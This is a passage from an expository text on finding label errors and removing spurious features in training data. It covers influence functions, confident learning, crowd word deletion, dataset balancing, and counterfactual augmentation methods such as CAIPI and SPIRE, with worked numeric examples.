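Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula instead gives a good estimate of what happens if an example loses its weight while the model's predictions stay close to what they were. They argue that this is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. That seems right in principle, since a reviewer needs a good ranking of the examples, not the exact size of each effect.

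Ranking by self-influence can also work poorly, however. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave random labels to 20% of 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). A reviewer following the self-influence ranking would have had to check 75% of the images to find 80% of the errors, barely better than the 80% needed when checking at random. Ko's team point out that self-influence depends on the size of an example's gradient, and that mislabelled images can have smaller gradients than clean ones. This could happen when a network has trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, which leaves little loss to reduce.

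Ko and colleagues' own method works in reverse. It trains the model a little further on the examples of interest and measures how much each training example's loss changes. The loss changes less for correctly labelled images because other images with the same label already support them. They report that this method found over 80% of the mislabelled images within the first 300 checks. This figure needs care because 80% of the 400 relabelled images would be 320, more than the number checked. It is possible if about a tenth of the random labels happened to be correct, leaving 360 real errors, but then nearly all of the first 300 images checked must have been mislabelled.

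Zhu and Cangelosi are more positive about self-influence after a similar test with 10% of labels changed, so the results probably depend heavily on the network and how the Hessian is approximated. They also measured how well influence scores predict a model's outputs after training on random halves of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.50 for MNIST and 0.43 for Food101, a set of food photographs. These scores are informative, but not nearly accurate enough to replace retraining.

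### Cheaper rankings

The obvious alternative is to sort examples by training loss, which takes one forward pass per example and no gradients or Hessian. For one image model, Ko and colleagues found that computing gradients took up to 10.9 times as long as making predictions and used up to 5.4 times as much memory.

*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compared loss and influence as ways to find wrong labels in 22 tabular datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are often the strongest models for such data. The researchers corrupted 40% of the training labels and simulated checking between 5% and 30% of the examples. The two best influence methods ranked slightly ahead of loss, but all three found similar numbers of errors. The influence methods also used a validation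 set, while loss needed only the training data.

Brophy and colleagues also found that leave-one-out retraining, which many people treat as the gold standard, was bad at choosing sets of influential examples. Removing a single example often changed the structure of the trees, and these changes obscured the effect the researchers wanted to measure. A more exact calculation of the effect of removing one example therefore doesn't guarantee a better set.

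Training loss has the same weakness as self-influence if the model has memorised its labels. Confident learning, a widely used method for finding label errors, avoids this by predicting each example with a model that didn't train on it. Developers split the data into parts, train on all but one, and predict the part they left out, until every example has a prediction. For each class j, they then compute a threshold:

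tⱼ = the average predicted probability of class j among examples labelled j

The method flags an example with a different label if the model's predicted probability for class j is at least tⱼ, the average probability it gives that class across examples labelled j. If posts labelled Christianity receive an average probability of 0.7 for that class, a post labelled atheism with a probability of 0.8 for Christianity is flagged. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be generally more confident about one class than another. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities and requires a few extra training runs.

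Loss or confident learning is the sensible place to start if the only goal is to find careless errors in a large dataset. Influence is worth computing for small or linear models, where the formula is accurate and fast, and for tracing particular wrong predictions back to the training examples behind them. Loss can't trace predictions this way, because it gives a training example the same score whichever prediction went wrong.

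### Errors that support each other

Randomly flipped labels are the easiest label errors to find, because each one is surrounded by correctly labelled examples. Real errors often have a common cause, such as an unclear instruction or an annotator who misreads one kind of scan. Similar examples then get the same wrong label, which makes each one look more normal.

In the example corpus, this quickly weakens the ranking. Suppose a logistic regression model sees only whether a post contains the header word, and some of the 40 atheism posts with the word are wrongly labelled "Christianity". If a is the share of the 40 still labelled atheism, the model predicts atheism for each of them with probability a. The self-influence is then 5a/(1 − a) for a wrongly labelled post and 5(1 − a)/a for a correctly labelled one. The factor of 5 is 200 posts divided by 40.

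| Wrong labels among the 40 posts | Score of each wrongly labelled post | Score of each correctly labelled post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 15 |

A single wrong label is impossible to miss, and ten are still easy to find. With 20, wrong and correct labels score equally, and with 30, the correct labels rank first, so the reviewer checks those before the wrong ones. The MNIST test is in the easy range because four-fifths of the nines kept their labels.

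Errors that agree with an artifact are even harder to find with this ranking. Suppose that 10 of the 40 posts with the header word are really about Christianity, but all 40 are labelled "atheism". The word predicts the recorded label perfectly, so all 40 posts score zero. The 60 atheism posts without the word score about 2.1 each, and the 100 posts labelled Christianity score 0.75 each. A reviewer who followed the ranking would read at least 160 correctly labelled posts before reaching the first error.

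Confident learning does no better with this model. The 10 wrong posts get a probability of zero for Christianity, so the method can't flag them, while the 60 correct atheism posts without the word are exactly at the threshold. Confident learning would be more likely to flag the wrong posts with a model that also uses the rest of the text, because those posts presumably contain the vocabulary of Christianity. The more a model relies on the artifact, the less it can help people find errors that the artifact hides.

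### Correct labels at the top of the list

A high self-influence score can also mean that an example is difficult. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST images, without planting any errors, and inspected the 20 with the highest scores. They judged 16 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. This is better evidence about real data than planted label flips provide, but it doesn't separate wrong labels from ambiguous digits. Some 3s looked like badly written 8s, and one 2 was barely legible. If the writer of a strange-looking 3 meant a 3, the label is right, and changing it would add an error.

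Koh and Liang found the same thing in photographs of dogs and fish. Their model gave the label of one training image a probability of 77%, the lowest of any, while the next lowest was 90%. That image contained both a dog and a fish, so neither label fully described it.

It is therefore risky to skip the reading and delete everything at the top of the list. Khanna's group tried this on MNIST, removing the training images most responsible for misclassified fours and nines. Accuracy improved as they removed up to 200 images, then fell when they removed 300, probably because the last hundred included too many useful ones. The improvement may also be overstated, since they measured accuracy on the same test set whose mistakes they had used to choose the images.

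### When annotators disagree

For some tasks, a label that looks wrong may record a different but reasonable reading. *INFFEED* (Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) covers hate speech, irony, sarcasm and stance (whether a text supports or opposes something), where annotators often disagree. The system trains on one part of the data and finds the most influential training examples for each text in another part. It then replaces each text's label with the result of a vote among those examples, without a person checking the change.

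On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, a BERT classifier's macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each class) rose from 0.622 to 0.653. Most of the other results also improved, though one of the two classifiers' scores on the irony dataset fell from 0.680 to 0.669. These scores measure agreement with test labels from the same source. They show that voting makes the training labels more consistent with the usual judgement, but not that the replaced labels were wrong. If a minority of annotators recognised an insult that the others missed, the vote would overwrite their correct labels. The same problem affects records of which model answer a person preferred.

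Banerjee's team also tested a version that uses human annotators. A model labelled a large batch of new texts, and the annotators rechecked only those with a negative influence on predictions for a validation set. After each round, the researchers trained again and looked for more such texts. Only about one text in a thousand needed checking, and they report that the final model came very close to one trained entirely on human labels. This is probably the better use of influence for subjective tasks, because a person makes the final decision and has few texts to check.

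A language model could do some of the checking. It hasn't learned the task from the labels under review, so a group of errors that support each other wouldn't necessarily mislead it. But Banerjee and colleagues also had GPT-4 classify the test texts without any training examples, and its macro F1 was 0.644 on HateXplain and 0.541 on a two-class sarcasm dataset. If it had flagged every label that differed from its own, it would have flagged many, probably including many defensible ones. GPT-4 is now old and newer models may do better, but they can't supply a single right answer where informed people disagree, and a model that misreads one kind of text will probably do so consistently. It seems safer to have people review the texts where the model's label differs from the existing one than to let the model overwrite labels.

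### What relabelling can do about an artifact

Suppose a reviewer does find the 10 Christianity posts that had the header word and the wrong label. After correction, 30 of the 40 posts with the word are about atheism, so the chance of "atheism" given the word falls from 100% to 75%. Only 37.5% of posts without the word are about atheism, so a model that uses only the word would be less confident than before but would still make the same predictions.

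All 200 labels in the original corpus are right, so the figure stays at 100%. Automatic relabelling would make the artifact stronger. The 60 atheism posts without the header word have the highest scores. If a program switched their labels, the word would separate the two classes perfectly, because all 40 posts still labelled atheism would contain it and none of the 160 labelled Christianity would.

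Influence can still help people find a problem of this kind, as Koh and Liang showed with hospital records. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which would return to hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The cause was hard to identify from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. All four labels were correct, so relabelling could not have repaired the model. A repair would have required restoring the missing children or otherwise changing what the model could learn from a patient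 being a child.

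## Removing words and other features that should not matter

All 200 labels in the example corpus are right, so a repair has to change the posts themselves. The simplest change is to delete the header word. In full, the procedure is:

1. Train a model and explain a small set of its predictions with scored words.
2. Ask people to mark the words that have no bearing on the task.
3. Delete the marked words from every training text, including texts that nobody looked at.
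4. Train a new model on what is left.
5. Explain the new model's predictions and start again, until people find nothing more to object to or run out of time.

The third step saves people work, because one person's objection to one post changes all 40 posts that contain the word. This is also risky, because the person's judgement was about only one of those posts.

### Three rounds of deletion by crowd workers

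Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on their newsgroup classifier, with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The workers had no background in machine learning and judged words only by their meaning. In the first round, ten workers each saw ten posts with ten scored words per post and marked the words to delete. Retraining without those words produced ten classifiers, one per worker. In the second round, five workers marked words to delete from each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of marking.

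The workers' classifiers were tested on the web pages about atheism and Christianity described earlier. Their average accuracy rose after every round, and the differences between them shrank. The gains were larger when the selection procedure chose the posts than when the posts were random, probably because the chosen posts repeated fewer words, which let workers remove more words.

Workers could see at most 300 words in three rounds, so the 200 or so they removed from chosen posts were at least two-thirds of what they saw. Perhaps most of the classifier's important words were accidental, but the workers may also have removed some useful words that the classifier did not need.

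None of the workers knew that the web pages existed, so they couldn't have chosen words to suit the test. In this respect the experiment is sounder than the one by Wu and colleagues, whose participants watched a score on 100 reviews as they worked. But 20 Newsgroups is full of obvious artifacts, and a dataset with subtler ones would be harder to clean in 11 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested only one kind of classifier.

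### Why held-out accuracy falls

The crowd workers started from the original classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues' manually cleaned version did better on the web pages (69.0% against 57.3%) but worse on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%). The example corpus can show why cleaning raises one accuracy and lowers the other. Suppose that a post's vocabulary points to the right class 60% of the time, whether or not the post has the header word. Of the posts without the header word, 36 about atheism and 40 about Christianity then have vocabulary that points to atheism. Christianity is still the better guess for these posts, so the most accurate rule ignores the vocabulary and uses only the header word. After someone deletes that word, the vocabulary is the only clue left and the model learns to use it.

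| Test data | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 70% | 60% |
| No header word | 50% | 60% |
| Header word only in 40 Christianity posts | 30% | 60% |

Held-out accuracy falls because the header word does predict the labels of held-out posts. Accuracy rises on the other tests because the header word had kept the model from using a weaker clue that also predicts the labels there. Held-out accuracy can therefore fall after a correct deletion, but it would probably also fall after deleting a useful word like "God", so the fall doesn't show whether the deletion was right.

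Explanations helped people choose the better of two classifiers when held-out accuracy was higher for the worse one. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts, with six words in each explanation, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. They tested several kinds of explanation, with 100 workers for each. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier with every kind, and best when they saw LIME's explanations of well-chosen posts.

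### Words that matter only in context

The word "posting" is irrelevant to religion wherever it appears, but many other words that predict a label too well are relevant in some texts. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a film director's name in a review with the word "not" in natural language inference. A review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant is still positive without his name. But when the premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", nobody can determine that the label is contradiction without knowing whether "not" is there.

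Deleting the word from the training data to remove an artifact would make the label wrong here. The hypothesis would become "The differential will grow", which the premise supports, but the label would still be contradiction. The same error would occur in every similar example.

Joshi and colleagues separate the two cases with a quantity from the study of causes, the probability of necessity:

PN(word, label) = the probability that the label would change if a different word that fits the context replaced this one, among examples that have both the word and the label

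A second quantity, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that putting the word into an example with another label would change that label to this one. Necessity and sufficiency are both low for a director's name. "Not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, because its effect depends on what it negates. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis also has high necessity and low sufficiency. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis lowers the overlap and makes the label neutral. But many hypotheses share all their words with the premise without following from it.

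Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on inference and then removed features from its internal representations. Removing a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted in the data hardly changed accuracy, but removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the examples where overlap points to the wrong label. Because they edited the representations and not the training texts, the result bears only indirectly on word removal, but it fits the example of the differential.

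Whether a word is necessary can also vary from sentence to sentence. "Titanic" is irrelevant in most film reviews, but not in one that describes a film as being on a similar level to Titanic. It therefore seems better to ask annotators whether replacing the word in a particular sentence could change the label than to ask whether the word is relevant, which invites an answer about the word in general. Asking about a few different sentences would show whether the answer is safe to apply everywhere.

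### Substitutes

Suppose that one author wrote all 40 posts with the header word, and that his name appears in those posts and no others. If someone deletes the header word, the chance of "atheism" given the name is still 100%, the same as it was given the header word. A model that learns the name scores 70% on held-out posts and 50% on posts without the name, so deleting the header word has not improved the model.

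Something close to this happened in 20 Newsgroups, where the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters after the headers were removed. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni add that some punctuation marks are more common in one class because of how the people writing in it use them. A person might remove a name, but is less likely to remove a comma.

Whether people can catch both clues in the first round depends on the model. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights divides the weight equally between two words that always occur together, so both would appear in the explanation. A decision tree needs only one of them and may not use the other until the first is removed. This is a good reason to repeat the procedure, but too many rounds would remove useful words. After the author's name, people would remove his signature, his favourite phrases and eventually the words he uses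 to argue about religion, some of which are good evidence of the topic.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that removing a feature can also cause problems when no other feature is a perfect substitute for it. They analysed linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Many settings of the parameters fit such data perfectly, and removing a feature changes which of them training finds. The new model can be more sensitive to other spurious features. Accuracy can fall even if the removed feature was uncorrelated with the target. They report the same results for non-linear models trained on toxic comments and on photographs of celebrities. They also describe robust self-training, a training method that removes spurious features without lowering overall accuracy.

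Deleting the most suspicious word therefore doesn't necessarily improve the model. The new model needs its own explanations and its own test on shifted data, and that test should vary both the deleted word and its likely substitutes.

### Gaps, masks and replacements

Deletion suits models that count words. The newsgroup classifier treated a post as an unordered list of words, so removing "Posting" left a normal list. If the word appears in a new post, this kind of classifier ignores it.

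Deleting a word from the training texts can make sentences ungrammatical or change their meaning, which matters for a language model because it takes whole sentences as input. The word may also still affect a pretrained model's predictions, because it appeared in the model's earlier training data. It is safer to delete the word from new inputs too, at least where it is never needed.

Masking replaces a word with a neutral placeholder, which keeps the sentence's structure, but the placeholder can predict the label as well as the word did. If a placeholder replaces the header word in the example corpus, it appears in 40 atheism posts and no Christianity posts. Grey patches over the hospital tags in a set of X-rays would have the same problem if only one hospital used tags. To make the placeholder uninformative, someone would have to add it to 40 Christianity posts as well, or mask words at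 random in both classes.

Developers can replace a word with a plausible alternative, for example by swapping one director's name for another. A language model can also suggest words that fit, which is how Joshi and colleagues propose to simulate changing a word. The replacements must not depend on the label, or they become new artifacts. Keeping the original text and adding the altered version as an extra example is a separate method.

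Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, automated replacement and left people out of it. Their system looks for texts whose surface differs most from texts with another label. It scores each word by how frequent it is in the text and how rare it is elsewhere, combines this with the word's position, and averages over the text to get a list of numbers ĝ(d). The text's shortcut score is then

γ(d) = 1 − the average cosine similarity between ĝ(d) and ĝ(d′), over all texts d′ with a different label

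GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model, rewrites the highest-scoring texts in several ways that should not change the label. The system keeps the version least likely to contain a shortcut and repeats the process until the classes look alike. For example, most claims containing "not" in the fact-checking dataset FEVER are labelled as refuted, so the system looks for other ways to word them.

Yang and colleagues report F1 scores 3.5% higher on FEVER and 6.5% higher on SNLI and MultiNLI than the best earlier methods that need no advance knowledge of the artifacts. These gains are useful when the artifacts are unknown. But the method's score for surface differences between classes doesn't distinguish accidental differences from meaningful ones. Rewriting by a language model can also introduce new patterns from that model. As an earlier section described, hypotheses written by GPT-4 revealed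 their labels more often than those written by crowd workers.

### Is every telltale word spurious?

So far, people have decided which words to remove by asking whether a word could be a reason for the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue for a much stricter standard. In any task that requires understanding language, they say, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" in a film review counts, since it can appear in a sarcastic remark or after a negation. Competent readers take in the whole sentence and wouldn't decide from that one word. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label:

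p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature xᵢ and label y

They use a simple model of human bias to explain how datasets depart from this standard. A person draws examples from a balanced source with two labels. Whenever an example contains a certain word and has the negative label, the person rejects it with probability r and draws another. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with the positive label is 1 / (2 − r). This is 50% without bias, 67% if r is one half and 100% if r is 1. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share.

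A larger dataset does make small biases easier to detect. For a word that appears n times, and has a given label in a share p̂ of cases, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where p₀ is the share expected without bias. For the header word in the example corpus, p̂ is 1, p₀ is 0.5 and n is 40, so z is about 6.3. A word that goes with atheism only 55% of the time gets the same score if it appears 4,000 times. Pointwise mutual information, the measure that Gururangan and colleagues used, would rank the second word far below the first because it ignores how often a word occurs.

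When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to about 28,000 words in SNLI, they found far more artifacts than earlier work had, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there". To see whether models learn these weaker links, they gave single words as inputs to a pretrained model that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher on average for the high-z words, and the differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. These effects are sizeable, but Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural. A model may treat "for" differently inside a sentence.

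Nobody could meet this standard by deleting words, because hardly any would be left. Eliminating the correlations would require balancing the data so that each word occurs equally often with each label.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that the standard treats very different correlations as equal. If reviewers tend to like pizza, then both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Another group of reviewers could plausibly dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as an insult. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore the one likely to fail on new data.

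A word can also matter without being correlated with the label. If half of the positive and half of the negative reviews in a dataset contain a negation, the word "not" has no correlation with the label, but adding or removing it still changes what a review means. Correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether a word should matter. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the subject can identify the harmful correlations. This supports using human feedback, because a person who crosses out "pizza" supplies knowledge that counts of words and labels don't contain.

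The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Gardner and colleagues grant that a system meant only to classify reviews accurately should use the word "amazing". Their standard applies to data meant to test whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for someone repairing a working classifier.

### The limits of balancing

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) assume for the sake of argument that every word is suspect, and consider what would happen if all of them were balanced. Their example has four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the data are balanced. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and one that has learned that "very good" is positive will misjudge "not very good".

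Balancing the pairs too would require "very good" to be negative as often as it is positive, and a model could then learn nothing from these four texts. In longer texts, balancing pairs would leave some information in combinations of three or more words. But balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would remove everything a model could learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

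They also doubt that perfectly balanced data is desirable. People fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, for instance that someone who receives a present is happy about it. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would lack these defaults. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, which developers have good reason to suppress. Otherwise they would prefer training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", and it answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant.

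The four-text example shows that balancing words can leave telltale pairs. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested whether this happens in real datasets. They kept every training example but weighted each one so that thousands of words came closer to an even split between the labels. This worked for three of the four datasets they tried, including SNLI. They then trained RoBERTa-large on the weighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples where a word appeared with its usual label and test examples where it appeared with an unusual one. A model that did not rely on the correlations should do equally well on both.

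The models became somewhat less biased, but strong evidence of bias remained, even in models without pretraining. The weighting had also strengthened the links between word pairs and labels, much as Schwartz and Stanovsky's example would suggest. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the data alone can't solve the problem.

That conclusion may be too broad to draw from an experiment that reweighted examples. In SNLI's training set, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. For contradictions to make up only a third of the total weight for this word, each of the 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction. A large model can memorise 13 sentences. Serrano and colleagues mention this lack of variety as a possible cause. Adding new examples of "nobody" with other labels might work better than giving the existing ones more weight.

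Joshi and colleagues found that the benefit of balancing depends on the kind of word or feature. They balanced the labels, trained a model only on examples with the feature and tested it on examples without it, and vice versa. For the planted exclamation marks, accuracy was much the same on examples with and without them. Models trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailment, although overlap did not predict the label in the training data. The two groups call for different knowledge. Knowing that a whole week is an entire week may be enough for a pair with high overlap, while a pair with low overlap may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

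Dataset makers have continued to use balancing. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese dataset about time and inference, applied the test from *Competency Problems* while examples were being generated, and changed words and templates that gave labels away. Most words in the finished dataset do not give labels away. Such changes are much easier to make in templates than in sentences that people have already written. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that simple features still predict the answers in benchmarks for large language models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) combines balancing with new examples written by a language model.

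## Adding altered copies that keep their label

Reweighting can't help with an artifact that never appears in one class. In the example corpus of 200 posts, every post with the header word is about atheism, and changing the weights doesn't change that. But someone can add the word to a copy of a post about the Gospels, and the copy is still about Christianity. Such a copy is a label-preserving counterexample. The original post stays in the training data, and the copy gives the model an example of the artifact in the class that lacked it.

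### From a correction to new examples

Teso and Kersting built CAIPI around such copies in 2018. The name is short for caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because the explanations come from LIME. CAIPI starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats these steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Choose an example from the pool, usually one that the model is unsure about.
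3. Predict its label and explain the prediction with scored parts, such as words or patches of an image.
4. Show a person the example, the prediction and the explanation. Collect the correct label and a list of the parts that the model was wrong to use.
5. For each part on the list, make c copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept.
6. Move the example from the pool to the training data, add the copies and train again.

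The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget runs out. If a person marks four words in a post and c is 3, that post yields 12 copies.

CAIPI makes copies only when the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, because people mark parts only in that case. Teso and Kersting call this case "right for the wrong reasons". One example is an atheism post that the model recognises by its header word. Ordinary labelling achieves little here, because the person would only confirm the label the model already predicts.

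CAIPI can replace a marked part's value with a random value, a fixed alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. For the header word, a random value means that a coin toss decides whether the copy contains it.

### Why the weights move

Teso and Kersting's argument for the method concerns linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the gap between the decision boundary and the closest examples. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and some boundary separates the classes perfectly. Training then looks for the smallest weights w, and an offset b, that satisfy

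y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example x

Each copy adds a constraint of this form. Take two copies x̄₁ and x̄₂ of the same example that are both exactly on the margin:

1. Both constraints hold with equality, so w·x̄₁ + b = w·x̄₂ + b.
2. Subtracting one side from the other gives w·(x̄₁ − x̄₂) = 0.
3. The copies differ only in the irrelevant feature, so the weight of that feature must be zero.

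If only one of the copies is on the margin, the equality does not hold and the weight can differ from zero. Teso and Kersting therefore say that adding copies pushes the model toward the right weights but only approximates a rule that would forbid wrong ones.

The argument also depends on the classes being separable. If other words separated the example corpus perfectly, adding copies of the 40 atheism posts without the header word would be enough to stop the model from relying on it. Those copies have to reach the margin on their other words, so putting weight on the header word would increase the total size of the weights with no benefit. When the other words separate the classes imperfectly, the header word remains useful, and training can leave weight on it.

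### A patch in the corner

To test the copies on a neural network, Teso and Kersting used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. They put a 4 × 4 pixel patch in a randomly chosen corner of each picture. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures, which makes this a shifted test. They then added one, three or five copies of every training picture, with random pixels in place of the patch.

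They compared the copies with a gradient penalty, which changes the training process instead of the data. It penalises the network if its output is sensitive to the marked pixels. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, published the results in this form:

| | No correction | One copy | Three copies | Five copies | Gradient penalty |
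|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Test accuracy | 48% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Teso and Kersting wrote that, with more copies, the network exceeded the 85% reached with the penalty, while Schramowski and colleagues described the two methods as performing similarly. The difference is too small to matter much.

One copy per picture already brings most of the gain, probably because it makes shade a much less reliable clue than the shape of a shoe or shirt. Suppose each of ten classes has its own shade, and the copies use those ten shades equally often. With one copy per picture, the chance that a picture of a given shade belongs to that shade's usual class falls from 100% to 55%. Three copies lower it to about 33% and five to 25%. If shade and class were unrelated, it would be 10%.

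The test conditions favoured the method. A program simulated the user and correctly marked the patch in every training picture, which no person would do for tens of thousands of pictures. Every picture also had a patch, so the copies spread the random shades over all ten classes.

Teso and Kersting also tried CAIPI on the atheism and Christianity posts from 20 Newsgroups, after removing headers and footers. The words in the explanations consistently agreed better with a list of relevant words when corrections were used than without them. But the list came from automatic feature selection, which kept about a fifth of the words. If it selected words by how well they predict the label, it could also have kept spurious words, such as the name of a frequent poster. In a separate test with coloured squares, the copies helped some types of classifier more than others.

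### Which posts need copies

Unlike the corner patch, the header word appears in only one class, so people using CAIPI can object to it only in the 40 atheism posts that contain it. The table compares adding copies of those 40 posts with adding copies of the whole corpus. The accuracies are those of the best rule for the enlarged training data, assuming, as in the previous section, that a post's vocabulary points to the right class 60% of the time. In the reversed test, the word appears only in 40 Christianity posts.

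| Copies added | Atheism posts with the word | Christianity posts with the word | Share that is atheism | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| One of each of the 40 posts, word at random | 60 | 0 | 100% | 68% | 48% |
| One of every post, word at random | 90 | 50 | 64% | 68% | 48% |
| Five of every post, word at random | 290 | 250 | 54% | 60% | 60% |
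| One of every post, word switched | 100 | 100 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Atheism's share of the posts containing the word stays at 100% however many copies of the 40 posts are added, because no Christianity post gains the word. The copies still help somewhat because half of them lack the word. Its absence becomes weaker evidence of Christianity, and the model starts to use the other words in posts that lack it. The model still classifies posts with the word as atheism, whatever else they contain.

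With one random copy of every post, the share falls to 64%. This is still above the vocabulary's 60% reliability, so the word determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. Two copies would lower the share to 58%, and the vocabulary would then determine the prediction. The number of copies needed therefore depends on how reliable the other clues are. If the vocabulary were right 90% of the time, one copy would be enough.

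Random copies never reach 50%, because the original posts remain in the data. Switching the word in one copy of each post does reach it, by removing the word from copies of the 40 posts that contain it and adding it to copies of the other 160. Someone who first counts how many posts under each label contain the word needs only 80 copies, removing the word from copies of the 40 atheism posts that contain it and adding it to copies of 40 Christianity posts. Posts with the word are then split 40 to 40 between the two labels, and posts without it 100 to 100.

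Taking values from the same class, one of the options in CAIPI, fails here because it reproduces any link between the part and the label. A copy of an atheism post would get the word 40% of the time, but a copy of a Christianity post never would. After every post is copied once, 80 atheism posts and no Christianity posts would have the word, so atheism's share of the posts with the word would still be 100%. In the clothing pictures, where the class fixes the shade, each copy would keep its original shade.

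Using a fixed value for the copies can fail too. If every copy leaves the header word out, the original 40 posts are still the only ones that contain it. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) describes CAIPI's third option as taking a value from the training data, without limiting it to the same class. This works better because a fifth of the copies in each class would get the word. Adding one copy of every post would lower the share to 75%.

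### Counting before copying

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, based SPIRE, a method for images, on this kind of counting. Their main example is a model that detects tennis rackets in photographs. It was correct on 86.6% of photographs with a racket and a person but only 41.2% of those with a racket and no person. When they hid the people in photographs that had both, the model's answer changed 63% of the time.

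The SPIRE paper compares its method with an earlier one that adds copies of photographs with the racket or the person removed, choosing at random when both are present. Suppose 200 photographs consist of 90 with both, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. After the earlier method adds its copies, 62% of the photographs with a person have a racket, compared with 33% of those without a person, so the person is still a clue. SPIRE adds photographs until there are 90 of each kind, which makes both figures 50%. Some of its edits add or remove the racket, which changes the label.

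For other tasks, such as telling runways from streets, no small edit to an image can change its label. In these cases, SPIRE removes the irrelevant object from a copy of every image that has it and adds it to a copy of every image that doesn't. The last row of the table shows the same approach for the header word.

Plumb and colleagues tried this on 1,134 photographs with "runway" in the caption and 12,543 with "street". Hiding the aeroplanes changed the model's prediction for half of the runway photographs that had any. On a balanced test, where aeroplanes were equally common in both classes, average precision rose from 48.9 to 83.2 out of 100. This measure summarises how well a model ranks the images of one class above the rest. On the original mix, it fell from 95.0 to 92.8. These figures are averages over 16 trials. The improvement on the balanced test varied a lot between trials, but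 it is far too large to be due to chance.

The same approach helped less when Plumb and colleagues applied it to 29 spurious patterns that a model had learned from all of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Average precision on balanced tests rose from 46.2 to 47.3. Runways and aeroplanes may be an unusually clear case.

### Traces of the editing

Edits can leave detectable traces in a copy. If SPIRE covered the people with grey boxes only in photographs that also had a racket, every photograph with a grey box would contain a racket, and the box would become the new artifact. Plumb and colleagues therefore try to make edited photographs equally common with and without the object of interest.

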